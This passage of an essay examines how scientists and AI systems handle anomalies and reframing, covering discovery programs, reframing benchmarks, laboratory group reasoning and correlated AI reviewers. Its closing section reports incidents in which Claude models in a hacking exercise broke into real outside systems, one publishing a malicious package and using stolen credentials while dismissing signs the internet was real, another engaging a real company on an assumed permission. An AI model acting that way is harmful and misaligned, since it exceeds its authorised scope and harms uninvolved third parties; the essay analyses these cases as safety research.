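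The students chose their own goals, so those who pursued the surprise may have been better at the task. A second study addressed this by changing the simulation so that students could reach their original goal. Once they reached it, they turned to the unusual findings and discovered the mechanism. This suggests that the unfinished goal had kept them from considering other explanations. An AI agent with a fixed objective may face the same obstacle, because its instructions can keep it pursuing a goal it cannot reach.

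Deepak Kulkarni and Herbert Simon had built the pursuit of surprises into a computer program, KEKADA, in 1988. They took its strategies from records of how scientists had worked. As Kulkarni and Simon (1990), in *Experimentation in Machine Discovery*, explain, the program sets an expected range before every experiment. It might predict that liver tissue will produce urea at a rate of between 2 and 10 units. If the measured rate is 20, KEKADA drops its current goals and works on the surprise, using strategies such as these:

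- Change the apparatus to make the effect larger and easier to study.
- If the process has several stages, test each one to find where the unexpected behaviour starts.
- Try related substances to see how general the effect is.
- Leave out one ingredient at a time to find which ones matter.
- Look for another anomaly that involves the same substance, and ask whether the two are parts of one mechanism.

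Kulkarni and Simon gave the program KEKADA a problem that the biochemist Hans Krebs had worked on in 1933, along with the surprising result that ornithine produces ammonia in kidney tissue. KEKADA tested related substances and concluded that amino acids in general have this effect.

Kulkarni and Simon found that KEKADA's strategy of dropping other work to pursue the latest surprise worked well on their historical problems. But those surprises were real effects, and a person typed in the results. In the main loop they describe, the program responds to an unexpected result by forming new hypotheses, without first repeating the experiment. Many contrary results in the laboratories Dunbar studied did not recur, so a program with this rule would have spent much of its time there explaining errors. Kulkarni and Simon concluded that KEKADA would not make a good experimental scientist in its existing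 form.

KEKADA's new hypotheses also came from templates written by its designers. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) describes this as a problem that early discovery programs faced and nobody has yet solved: how a machine can change the language in which it represents the world and invent concepts its designers did not specify. Schunn and Klahr (1995), in *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery*, treat the search for new ways of representing data as separate from the searches for new hypotheses, experiments and experimental methods. Language models can at least state a hypothesis in any terms, so their limits are less obvious than KEKADA's.

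### Why updating beliefs is not enough

Bayes' rule tells an investigator how to divide belief among the hypotheses on a list. It does not add to the list, and it can produce great confidence in the best of several bad options. Suppose one model gives the observed data D a probability of one in a million, and a second gives them one in a hundred million. If the investigator starts with equal belief in each, then

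P(M₁ | D) = 10⁻⁶ / (10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.99.

The first model gets 99% of the belief because it did a hundred times better than the other, but both could still be badly wrong.

The low probabilities do not prove that the explanations are wrong, because any particular set of detailed data is improbable. A fair coin has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing any given sequence of 20 tosses. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time has roughly a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of producing a given sequence with 10 heads and 10 tails. If an investigator considers only these two coins and sees heads and tails alternate for all 20 tosses, they will be 99% confident that the coin is fair. Yet hardly anyone who saw that sequence would think the tosses were independent.

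A predictive check exposes the problem. The investigator chooses some feature of the data, T, and asks how often a model would produce data at least as extreme:

p = P(T(D_new) ≥ T(D) | M),

where D_new stands for new data generated by the model. A suitable feature here is the number of times the result switches between heads and tails. The table compares the alternating sequence with an ordinary-looking one that also contains 10 heads.

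| | Alternating sequence | Ordinary sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in 20 tosses | 10 | 10 |
| Belief in the fair coin after updating | 99% | 99% |
| Switches between heads and tails | 19 | 10 |
| Chance that a fair coin gives at least this many switches | 1 in 524,288 | 1 in 2 |

Updating gives the same result for both sequences, because under these models only the number of heads matters. The check shows that the fair coin explains one sequence but not the alternating one. The biased coin explains the alternating sequence even less well, giving it a chance of about 1 in 45 million.

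Once somebody thinks of the right kind of model, updating works very well. Suppose the investigator adds a model of a device that reverses its previous result 95% of the time, and gives it an initial probability of 1 in 10,000. After the alternating sequence, its probability is 97.5%. An investigator who reserves some belief for "something else" in advance can't update that belief with Bayes' rule, because doing so requires the probability of the data under "something else", which nobody can calculate without saying what it is.

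A predictive check reveals a fault only if the investigator picks a feature that the model fails to reproduce. A check on the number of heads, for example, would have shown nothing wrong. An investigator who picks the feature after looking at the data will also find apparent faults by chance, so a striking pattern needs to be tested on fresh data.

Sometimes the revealing feature is missing from the data. In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta describes how William Farr mapped cholera deaths in mid-nineteenth-century London. Farr believed that bad air caused the disease, and he found that deaths were much more common on low ground, where he thought harmful vapours collected. The pattern was real, but low-lying districts were also closer to the contaminated Thames. Djajadikerta argues that an AI system trained on Farr's records might have predicted the next outbreak well without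 arriving at the idea of a waterborne microbe. That is plausible for a system confined to the records. John Snow made progress on cholera by finding out which company supplied each household's water, and an agent that can collect new data could in principle do the same.

A new explanation also has to rule something out. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) demonstrates this with simplified models of chaotic systems. A good simplified model should predict how its own variables will change. A model that represents every state as zero does this perfectly, because its next value is always zero, and it passed the prediction test on 124 of 129 published systems. It failed on all 129 when it also had to preserve measurable quantities chosen in advance. Similarly, "entry and disease have separate causes" would fit almost any distribution of B-cells, so the immunologists had to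 say what the two causes were before an experiment could contradict the explanation.

### Testing AI systems on changes of frame

The same October 2026 paper includes a small test of whether a language model can recognise a reframing. In each of five episodes, an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters chose which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence. Three episodes came from the history of physics, and two were invented. In one of the historical episodes, distant supernovae were unexpectedly dim, and the model chose between dark energy and a grey dust that blocks the light. The model saw each episode in three versions. The first kept the real terms, the second renamed every identifier, and the third also removed the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data.

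| Episode | Real terms | Renamed | Renamed, no fit statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Guessing would give 50%. According to the paper, the model was recalling the outcomes rather than judging the explanations. Relativity remained easy because its central formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

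Recall cannot be the whole explanation, though, because accuracy also fell from 83% to 25% on the invented episodes, which have no history to remember. Renaming the variables hides their meaning as well as making an episode harder to recognise, and a physicist might also struggle to judge an explanation with its terms disguised. Excluding the relativity episode, the model was right in only 17 of the 48 renamed trials, fewer than guessing would be expected to give, so something may have biased it towards the wrong answer. Each result comes from repeating the same few episodes 12 times on one fairly small model. The model also only had to choose between two explanations, which is much easier than thinking of one.

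A model asked to explain altered physics cannot have memorised the explanation. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, June 2026) gave three models 10 to 12 everyday observations from each of three worlds with unfamiliar rules. In one observation, a block moved at full speed as soon as someone began to pull it. The models had to propose rules that explained all the observations, restate those rules precisely, and use them to predict new cases. Each stage ran in a fresh session that carried over only the text of earlier answers. Zhang banned words such as "acceleration" and "energy" to stop the models from falling back on textbook physics.

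| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force sets speed instead of acceleration | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Every measured quantity shrinks by 1% a second | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

To pass, a model had to succeed at every stage, and in the first two worlds its rules also had to be well organised. The scores therefore understate how well the models worked out the physics. In the first world, GPT-5.5 proposed correct rules and made correct predictions in all five runs, but three failed because the rules were badly organised. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a more serious problem there, because in four of its five runs it described ordinary physics instead of that world's physics.

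In the shrinking world, the models made 60 numerical predictions. All had the right direction of change, but 23 had the wrong size, usually because the model calculated as if energy were the thing shrinking. A model could therefore state the new rule in words and still calculate with the old one. If a weight on a spring starts with a 10 cm swing that shrinks by 1% a second, the swing will be 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. If the energy shrinks at that rate instead, the swing will be 6.1 cm, because energy depends on the square of the swing.

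Zhang also asked the models to review their work. In each world, they failed to report any earlier error in at least two-thirds of the runs that contained one. A model that does not notice the mismatch between its rule and its arithmetic has no reason to revise either. These models are no longer the newest, and five runs are too few to rank them. The models were also told that an explanation was needed, whereas a scientist whose theory has worked for years has to recognise this without being told.

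Another approach is to train a model only on old text and see whether it can make a discovery that came later. In early 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed giving an AI system everything known before 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model that shows how difficult this would be. It has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from about 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913.

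It is hard to keep later knowledge out of a model trained on historical text. Scanned books carry library stamps and modern notes, and the usual ways of teaching a model to follow instructions rely on modern writers or models. Luo and colleagues therefore built their example answers for this training from words in the historical sources. They report that a larger model, meant to know nothing after 1930, correctly named the US president of 1936. If a model meant to know only what came before relativity produced the theory, researchers would first have to rule out a leak of later knowledge.

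A failure would be just as hard to interpret. TypewriterLM answered 43% of the questions on an easy science test correctly, compared with 77% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. A model that struggles with school science would be unlikely to find general relativity even if it had no special difficulty with reframing. A fair version of Hassabis's test would first need to establish the model's general ability and its ignorance of later events. Luo and colleagues evaluated both for TypewriterLM.

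### Does reframing require something language models lack?

In *LLMs Can't Jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models are incapable of this kind of step in principle. He distinguishes three kinds of inference: deduction works out what follows from given rules, induction finds a general rule in repeated cases, and abduction proposes a new assumption that would explain a surprising result. Zahavy accepts that language models can do the first two, but argues that Einstein's leap to general relativity depended on imagining the physical experience of falling, which language models have never had.

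Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, agree that something is missing but doubt that it is a body. Their counterexample is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in discrete amounts, E = hν, where ν is the radiation's frequency and h is a constant. Classical physics implied that a hot object should radiate infinite energy at high frequencies. Planck changed a mathematical assumption without needing to imagine any sensations. Balani and Panda also cite two replies to Zahavy. The first is that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction. The second is that some discoveries consist of recognising that two known structures are the same.

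The studies of working scientists support this part of their case. Physicists used mental simulation to resolve anomalies, much as Zahavy's account of Einstein suggests, but the immunologists used analogies with other experiments and diseases to split their mechanism in two.

Balani and Panda's own proposal is that a system will give up a basic rule only if being wrong costs it something. They write this as

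∂E_cost / ∂ε > 0,

where ε is the size of the error and E_cost is the physical cost of the computation. A language model uses no more energy to produce a false sentence than a true one, so it fails the condition. As evidence, they cite experiments in which a Llama model's accuracy fell from 100% on familiar problems to 17% on unfamiliar ones while its uncertainty about the next word hardly changed.

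This does not establish that such a cost is necessary. Uncertainty about the next word is different from doubt about a theory, and a model can assign high probability to every word in the sentence "this theory has failed". It is also unclear that Planck's brain used more energy because classical physics was wrong. The costs Balani and Panda describe in his case are years of failed attempts, which a research agent could also record and act on. EvoSCM already revises its rival models in response to prediction errors, without hardware changes. Balani and Panda propose tests of their idea but have not run them. Their historical example is also weaker than it looks, because the phrase "ultraviolet catastrophe" dates from 1911 and many historians doubt that the infinity drove Planck.

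Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, reject the assumption behind the dispute, that a discoverer must have certain human capacities. They point to Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who noticed a repeating signal in the output of a radio telescope in 1967, when she was a second-year doctoral student. She could not explain it at the time and did not know whether it mattered. The signal came from the first known pulsar, and people rightly credit her with discovering it. Duede and Friedman conclude that discovery depends on dealing successfully with a gap in knowledge, either by revealing one, as she did, or by bridging a known one, as AI systems did when they learned to predict protein shapes.

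Their argument about who or what deserves credit removes a reason for thinking that AI systems cannot discover anything, but it leaves open how good those systems are at revealing gaps. In July 2026, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues reviewed AI's contributions to physics in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* and found many new solutions and some new equations. Their table of examples has only a question mark in the entry for a new mathematical framework created by AI. They think the missing skill is asking the right question, but they also note that the best-known systems were built for accurate prediction, so the question mark partly reflects what people have asked AI to do.

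### What the mathematical proofs of 2026 show

In May 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found a construction that exceeds the proposed limit, and OpenAI checked it with nine outside mathematicians. By the end of the year, AI systems had settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

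These results are strong evidence against the idea that language models can only recombine what people have already worked out. A problem that experts have failed to solve for decades usually needs a new representation, and finding one is a kind of reframing. The Erdős result also contradicted the conjecture, so the model was not just arguing for the answer that the problem's author expected.

Mathematical ability may help with scientific frames too. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* examines eight episodes in which particle physicists introduced a new concept, and four of them involved no anomalous measurement. For instance, physicists proposed the charm quark to cancel an effect that the existing theory predicted but that should not occur, and experimenters found the quark later. A system that can prove theorems could look for such conflicts inside a theory.

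The proofs do not test the ability to form a new question from an unexpected result. Erdős had stated precisely what would count as an answer, and his question allowed for the conjecture being false. Mathematicians can also check a finished proof step by step, so a solver never has to decide whether a contrary result came from a contaminated sample. Zhang similarly argues that in AI for science generally, people supply the framework and the standard of success, and the system works within them. The immunologists had no such problem statement. Until the cells turned up in the wrong organs, nobody in the laboratory had asked whether entering an organ and making it ill were two different things.

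## How groups settle whether an anomaly is real

The immunologists who split one disease mechanism into two developed the new theory together. Dunbar calls this distributed reasoning, in which one person draws a conclusion and someone else builds on it or replaces it.

### What colleagues change in a meeting

The immunology group discussed unexpected findings more than expected ones, with 176 comments against 23, but these counts don't show whether the discussion changed anyone's conclusions. Dunbar examined that question by analysing one talk in the laboratory that studied HIV. A postdoctoral researcher presented five sets of findings and drew 11 general conclusions from them about how the virus works. The other members limited, expanded, replaced or discarded seven of the 11. In the same laboratory, 30% of inferences combined a premise from one person with a premise from another, and 12%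 involved more than two people.

The seven changes come from a single talk, and changing a conclusion doesn't always improve it. But they suggest how a group can help with an anomaly. People in psychology experiments find it very hard to think of an alternative to a conclusion they have just drawn, and a colleague who pictures the problem differently can suggest an alternative.

Who contributes to a group's reasoning depends partly on who is presenting. In *Distributed Reasoning*, Dama and Dunbar (1996) compared three meetings where a graduate student presented with three where a technician did. They divided the recordings into two-minute segments and measured how much of each segment consisted of people adding to one another's reasoning. When a student presented, comments by the head of the laboratory accounted for 31% of the variation in this measure, and comments by everyone else for 21%.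 When a technician presented, the figures were 16% for the head and 50% for everyone else.

A comment that adds to someone's reasoning counts on both sides of this calculation, so some association is inevitable. The difference between students and technicians is more informative, although it could reflect the complexity of their experiments as well as their status. Contrary to their expectations, Dama and Dunbar also found more joint reasoning when people discussed future experiments than when they described findings. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a reviewer who sees only the finished write-up gets involved after the stage when colleagues contribute most.

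Jang and Ko (2017), in *Sources of scientific creativity*, repeated Dunbar's measurements at the Korea Research Institute of Chemical Technology, where they worked. They followed a team of six that was trying to coat porous crystals with films built up one atomic layer at a time. In two meetings the team discussed 15 findings, of which eight were unexpected and seven came from exploratory experiments with no prediction. Colleagues made 67 comments on the unexpected findings, about eight per finding, and 21 on the exploratory ones, or three per finding. This matches the American pattern, except that the unexpected findings are compared with exploratory ones because there were no expected findings.

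The Korean presenter seemed readier to blame mistakes. Jang and Ko divided the presenter's reasoning about unexpected findings into 21 blocks, but their text and table give different counts, eight and 13, for the blocks that blamed an error. Their conclusion that the Korean researchers tended to treat surprises as mistakes fits the count of 13. Even eight of 21 is a much larger share than the 10% in the American immunology laboratory. An interviewee suggested that public institutes leave less time for puzzling results than universities do because they have to meet targets on schedule.

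The contrast may have a simpler cause. The Korean team was developing a technique, so it had good reason to suspect the technique. American university laboratories also blamed the method first for most contrary results, when researchers counted one explanation per result. The Korean colleagues actively revised the presenter's conclusions, expanding three of the eight and replacing three more. They discarded none outright, but they changed about as large a share as the HIV group did.

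### Do mixed laboratories do better?

Dunbar thought that groups reason well when their members know different things. In a 1995 chapter, quoted in the blog post *how real science labs work* (2014), he reported that when the scientists in a laboratory all had similar backgrounds, they dealt with problems by adjusting temperatures, concentrations and other variables until the experiment worked. In his view, people who all know the same things can offer no more analogies together than one of them could alone.

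In the best-known example, two laboratories had proteins that kept sticking to a filter. Lehrer (2009) tells the story in the Wired article *Accept Defeat*, which the blog post *Dunbar and Cross Functional Teams* (2010) quotes at length. One laboratory was made up of *E. coli* specialists, who spent several weeks testing one fix after another. The other had biochemists, molecular biologists, geneticists and medical students, who discussed the problem in a meeting and, after an unpromising start, solved it in about ten minutes.

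This comparison covers one problem in two laboratories, which may have differed in more than their members' training. Both groups also knew from the start that something was wrong with the method, so their task was to repair a technique, which is easier than recognising that a shared theory is false.

Dunbar's counts cast some doubt on the idea that mixed groups succeed because they produce more analogies. Over four meetings each, his four laboratories used 25, 30, 31 and 13 analogies. The laboratory with 30 made limited progress on its two projects, while the one with 13 was developing a new account of HIV and had invented a widely cited technique. Later summaries overstate the evidence. For example, Schunn writes in *Harnessing analogies for creativity and problem solving* that the multidisciplinary laboratories were "much more successful" and that analogies were a key reason.

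Wiley and Jolly (2003) wrote in *When two heads are better than one expert* that no experiment had yet shown that varied knowledge helps a group. Most experiments had found that people produce fewer ideas in groups than they do separately. Wiley and Jolly tested 21 pairs of students on word puzzles, some of which misled anyone who knew a lot about baseball. In one, the student had to find a word that goes with "plate", "broken" and "shot". A baseball fan thinks of "home", which fits only the first two, and has trouble getting to the answer, "glass".

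Pairs of fans and pairs of novices each solved about six of the ten misleading puzzles, while mixed pairs solved eight. With only seven pairs of each kind, the mixed pairs' lead was statistically significant over the novice pairs but not over the fan pairs. In the mixed pairs, each partner contributed about half of the correct answers. Pairs that included a fan said the misleading baseball answer aloud more often than novice pairs did, which may have helped them see that it wouldn't work.

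That explanation would not require a partner with different knowledge. Pairs of fans and mixed pairs both solved roughly two more puzzles than expected from earlier studies of people working alone. Talking to any partner seems to have helped the fans, and a partner with a different background may have helped a little more. The case for mixed laboratories is plausible, but the evidence is limited to a handful of groups and a puzzle task about baseball.

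### Who decides that an apparatus works?

Sociologists who observed laboratories in the 1970s and 1980s gave the group a larger role than Dunbar did. In their view, colleagues help an individual find the right explanation and also decide together what counts as a result. Knorr-Cetina, reviewing the first of these studies, identifies a shared "constructivist" view of science and the idea that research is opportunistic and depends on local circumstances.

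Bruno Latour spent about two years at the Salk Institute, and in *Laboratory Life* (1979) he and Steve Woolgar described how a claim becomes a fact. At first, people qualify the claim by saying, for example, who reported it and with what assay. If it succeeds, they drop the qualifications and eventually stop mentioning the claim because everyone takes it for granted. If it fails, colleagues attach more and more conditions, until the statement is about the assay rather than the substance being studied. Latour and Woolgar concluded that reality cannot explain why a dispute ended, because scientists agree on what is real only once the dispute is over.

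Michael Lynch studied artifacts in a laboratory that examined brain tissue under an electron microscope. Some were easy to identify, such as the mark of a knife on a slice of tissue. In other cases, an expected effect did not appear and nothing in the image explained why. The researchers then had to argue about whether the procedure had failed, based on what they knew of the person, the equipment and the day's work.

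In 1987 Susan Leigh Star and Elihu Gerson described an anomaly as an interruption of work, which the people affected have to deal with before they can carry on. Star and Gerson followed one anomaly in neuroscience from 1870 to their own time. Researchers may come to call an anomaly a mistake, an artifact, a fraud or a discovery, and the label can change. An artifact they once found unacceptable may become acceptable, for instance, or its importance may change as they find ways to control it. The worm experiment fits this description, since the embryos that died after the control injection were an embarrassment in 1995 and a clue to a discovery by 1998, although nothing about them had changed.

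The evidence had changed, because Fire's and Mello's groups had purified the strands and tested them separately. The sociologists are right that people negotiate over anomalies and that deadlines, reputations and equipment affect the outcome, but that doesn't mean negotiation alone decides it. If purified single strands had silenced the gene as well as double strands did, that result would have counted strongly against Fire's hypothesis, however well he argued for it.

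Harry Collins gave the most serious reason for doubting that experiments can settle whether an anomaly is real. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that large aluminium cylinders in his laboratory had detected gravitational waves. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. To know whether a detector works, physicists have to know whether it gives the right result. But the right result depends on whether there are waves to detect, and finding that out requires a detector that works. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. He argued that scientists escape it only by relying on other considerations, such as how much they trust the person who built the apparatus.

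Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that calibration breaks the circle. Experimenters can test a detector without knowing whether gravitational waves exist, by feeding it a pulse of known energy and seeing whether it responds. Weber's critics did this, and their detectors picked up the test pulses better than his. Weber objected that real waves might not resemble the pulses, and that his way of analysing the data suited real waves better. Some critics then analysed their own data his way and still found nothing. Weber had also reported that his detector and one in another laboratory registered signals at the same moments. But the two laboratories had recorded the time differently, and the signals were about four hours apart.

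Calibration is what Baker and Dunbar call a known standard, and it shares the weakness of other known standards, because a detector could respond to test pulses but miss real waves. Collins replied to Franklin that calibration settles a dispute only among people who accept that the test signal is similar enough to the real one. But that similarity is an auxiliary assumption that experimenters can also test. Weber's critics did so when they tried his analysis, and they made his claim much less likely without reaching certainty.

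The researchers who graded GPT-6 Astra faced a small version of the regress when the model disagreed with their answer key. They resolved it by going back to the calculations, which they could check line by line without first deciding whether to trust the model or the key.

### Ten reviewers with one blind spot

A developer can have far more AI agents review one another's work than would attend any laboratory meeting. The extra reviewers add less if they make the same mistakes. Copies of one model have learned from the same data, so they are likely to share some false assumptions.

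Suppose a result contains a flaw, and each reviewer has a 50% chance of spotting it. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the chance that ten of them all miss it is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. Now suppose that the reviewers are copies of one model and that 30% of flaws fall in a blind spot, where no copy ever sees them. Each copy catches 71% of the other flaws, so its overall success rate is still 50%. The chance that at least one of n copies catches a flaw is

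P = (1 − b) × [1 − (1 − c)ⁿ],

where b is the share of flaws in the blind spot (0.3) and c is the chance of catching any other flaw (0.71).

| Reviewers | Flaws caught if errors are independent | Flaws caught by copies with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 64% |
| 5 | 97% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 70% |

After the first few copies, adding more catches almost no additional flaws. One copy and one reviewer whose errors are unrelated to the copy's would together catch 75% of flaws, more than any number of copies could alone.

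Agreement among copies is also misleading. Suppose 20% of results are flawed and reviewers never object to a sound one. If one copy approves a result, the chance it is flawed falls from 20% to 11%, and if all ten approve, it falls only to 7%. Ten independent approvals would reduce it to about one in 4,000, so someone who mistook the copies for independent reviewers would be far too confident. The same arithmetic applies to people, including a laboratory full of *E. coli* specialists.

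The 30% is invented for the example, and the true figure will vary with the model and the kind of flaw. Blind spots can come from the task as well as the model. The apparent success of Shin's test, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked GPT-4o-mini's radiology reports, may not have come from mixing models. GPT-4o-mini almost always reported the dangerous findings itself when the question was broad, so a second copy might have done as well if asked to look for critical omissions. An experimenter would have to give both reviewers the same instructions to measure what a different model contributes.

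### What AI systems rarely propose

A group of agents can consider a new explanation only if one of them thinks of it. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared hypotheses from people and models. The researchers extracted the scientific puzzle from each of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, removed anything that gave away the preprint authors' hypotheses, and asked 26 language models to propose their own. They invited the preprint authors to rate the models' hypotheses, and 5,259 scientists gave usable ratings.

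Unlike the seven reasoning models, the 19 models that answer without first reasoning at length tended to propose similar hypotheses. Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in diversity between the reasoning models' hypotheses and those of the human authors. Concern about a narrow range of ideas therefore applies mainly to a type of model that leading research agents no longer rely on.

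*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) is less reassuring. It covers 219,655 ideas that five agent frameworks generated from small sets of earlier papers. The ideas were less varied than human-authored papers, both within and across research areas, even though one framework told its agents to be "very innovative" and another rewarded novelty in every round. Bao and colleagues gave each model a puzzle that a scientist had already chosen, whereas these agents had to come up with research ideas from the literature. Reasoning models may propose varied answers to a given question but still choose from a narrow range of questions.

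Varied hypotheses can also share an assumption, so their errors may not be independent. Models seem to share the assumption that there is an effect to explain. Bao and colleagues counted substantive null hypotheses, in which the researcher predicts that an expected effect is absent. Human authors proposed one in 0.8% of papers, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed a null, no model did. Neither giving the models more of the paper nor letting agents search the web closed the gap.

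This matters because someone in the group has to be willing to suggest that an anomaly isn't real. The excess of photon pairs at the Large Hadron Collider in 2015 had no physical cause, and a group that proposed only mechanisms would never have reached that conclusion. However, predicting that a treatment will have no effect is different from suspecting that a colleague's surprising result is noise, and Bao and colleagues tested only the first. The comparison also favours the authors, because they wrote their papers with the results in hand. Some may have framed a null hypothesis after finding no effect, while the models were given only the puzzle.

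Published science contains few null results, which could explain why models trained on it seldom propose them. The later training that makes models agreeable to users is unlikely to be the main cause, because models without it did not consistently propose more null results.

Bao and colleagues also tested models as judges. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the experts' on novelty, feasibility or probability of being true. The experts rated weak ideas harshly, while the models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Telling the models to use extreme scores barely helped. A reviewer that rates almost everything favorably is of little use for deciding whether an anomaly is real.

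Using AI judges from different companies does not guarantee that their biases will cancel out. Two such judges both favoured AI-generated hypotheses over the authors' own. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI-generated hypotheses an average of 7.30 out of 9 for novelty and the authors' hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The experts' ratings do not support this preference.

These judges are well behind the models of late 2026, and training can produce better ones. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small 14-billion-parameter model on the scientists' preferences. It outperformed the best existing judges by up to 27%, and it agreed with the experts more than reviewers agreed with one another.

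A judge trained on the scientists' preferences would also have learned their prejudices. The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, and a hypothesis's probability of being true mattered more than twice as much to them as its novelty. An explanation that breaks with a field's assumptions is likely to look both unfamiliar and improbable at first. The judge might therefore reject weak ideas more reliably but also reject explanations of this kind.

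### The dispute over the 950 agents

In September 2026, a group of AI agents gave biologists an anomaly to judge. Anthropic announced on 23 September that it had set up a molecular biology laboratory where Claude agents read the literature and form hypotheses, and human scientists test them. According to MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026), a system of 950 agents searched DNA sequences for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern around a known enzyme. Anthropic said that nobody had described this pattern before, called it the laboratory's first discovery, and compared it to the pattern that led to the gene-editing technique CRISPR.

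The announcement angered some biologists. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding a cluster of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the criticism. Critics also cited earlier research and accused Anthropic of exaggerating. MIT Technology Review accepts that narrowing down a huge number of sequences is valuable, but asks for a clearer standard of what counts as a discovery. It also reports a broader objection to presenting an AI system as the discoverer, because knowledge comes from many people working together with a growing set of tools.

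The history of CRISPR partly supports both sides. Japanese researchers reported the strange repeats in *E. coli* DNA in 1987 but did not know what they were for. Experiments did not show until 2007 that the repeats are part of a bacterial immune system, and the gene-editing technique followed in 2012. Noticing the repeats was therefore a small part of the work, as the critics would expect, but it was a real contribution, and biologists credit the researchers for it.

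Duede and Friedman count revealing a gap in knowledge as discovery, so by their standard the agents could deserve credit without knowing what the pattern does. The objection that the search was easy would then matter less than the objection about earlier research, because nobody can reveal a gap that others have already described. People who know the literature on these enzymes can settle whether others had described this one. The comparison with CRISPR depends on what the pattern does in a living cell, which only experiments can show.

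The number of agents indicates how much material the system could search in 21 hours, but it has no bearing on either question. Even if all 950 agents had agreed that the pattern was new and important, their agreement would have been little more evidence than the opinion of a few, because they were all copies of Claude.

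## When the false assumption concerns the AI's own situation

The agents that searched DNA sequences had to work out what a pattern in the data meant. An agent can also be wrong about its own situation. Some of its assumptions come from the people who set the task, who may tell it that the environment is a simulation, that the data are clean, or that the grader (the program that scores its work) is correct.

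Scientists accept a theory because of earlier experiments and need further experiments to test it, whereas an agent accepts a premise about its own situation because somebody stated it. That person can often find out whether the premise is true. Guo and Kemphues had nobody to ask why their control had failed, but an agent that finds a live website where it expected a simulation can stop and ask. Stopping can be right even when the premise is probably true, because an agent that acts on a false one may harm people before anyone notices.

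### Signs that the internet was real

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems. Each model was doing an exercise in which it had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents comprised seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

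In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model had seen many signs that the internet was real, including genuine web addresses and a defence against automated sign-ups. It wrote that the defence "smells like the REAL internet", but in the next step decided the internet was probably simulated. When security scanners installed the package, the model treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

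Anthropic then showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79% of the items as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It had described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and had not addressed whether it was real in the other 27%.

The gap between 79% and 1% exaggerates the bias. Anthropic asked the fresh copies directly whether the evidence was real, without telling them that there was no internet access. Such a statement from a usually reliable source is also evidence, so a model that has read it should be slower to conclude that an ambiguous sign is real.

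But the signs should add up. Suppose a model initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the internet is real, and each sign is three times as likely if it is real as if it isn't. One sign raises the probability to only 3%, so dismissing that sign seems reasonable. Ten independent signs raise it above 99%. A model that dismisses each sign and goes back to 1% will never conclude that the internet is real.

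In another incident, an internal research model did run extensive tests, and it concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. Some of the evidence was ambiguous, such as replies that arrived implausibly fast. Still, a fresh copy of the model classified 66% of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, while the original had classified only 31% that way. As with the transparent crystal sphere that Galileo's opponent put around the moon, no observation could count against the replica hypothesis, because a perfect replica would look exactly like the real internet.

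### Evidence that changed what the models wrote but not what they did

To find out what would have stopped Mythos 5, Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan. With stronger signs that the situation was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of them, about as often as before. When the model saw an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated route instead.

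Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but the company's name nearly matched the fictional one, and the model assumed that the organisers had included it. This false assumption was about permission, so further evidence that the company was real hardly changed how often the model engaged with it in replays (69% before, 67% after). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

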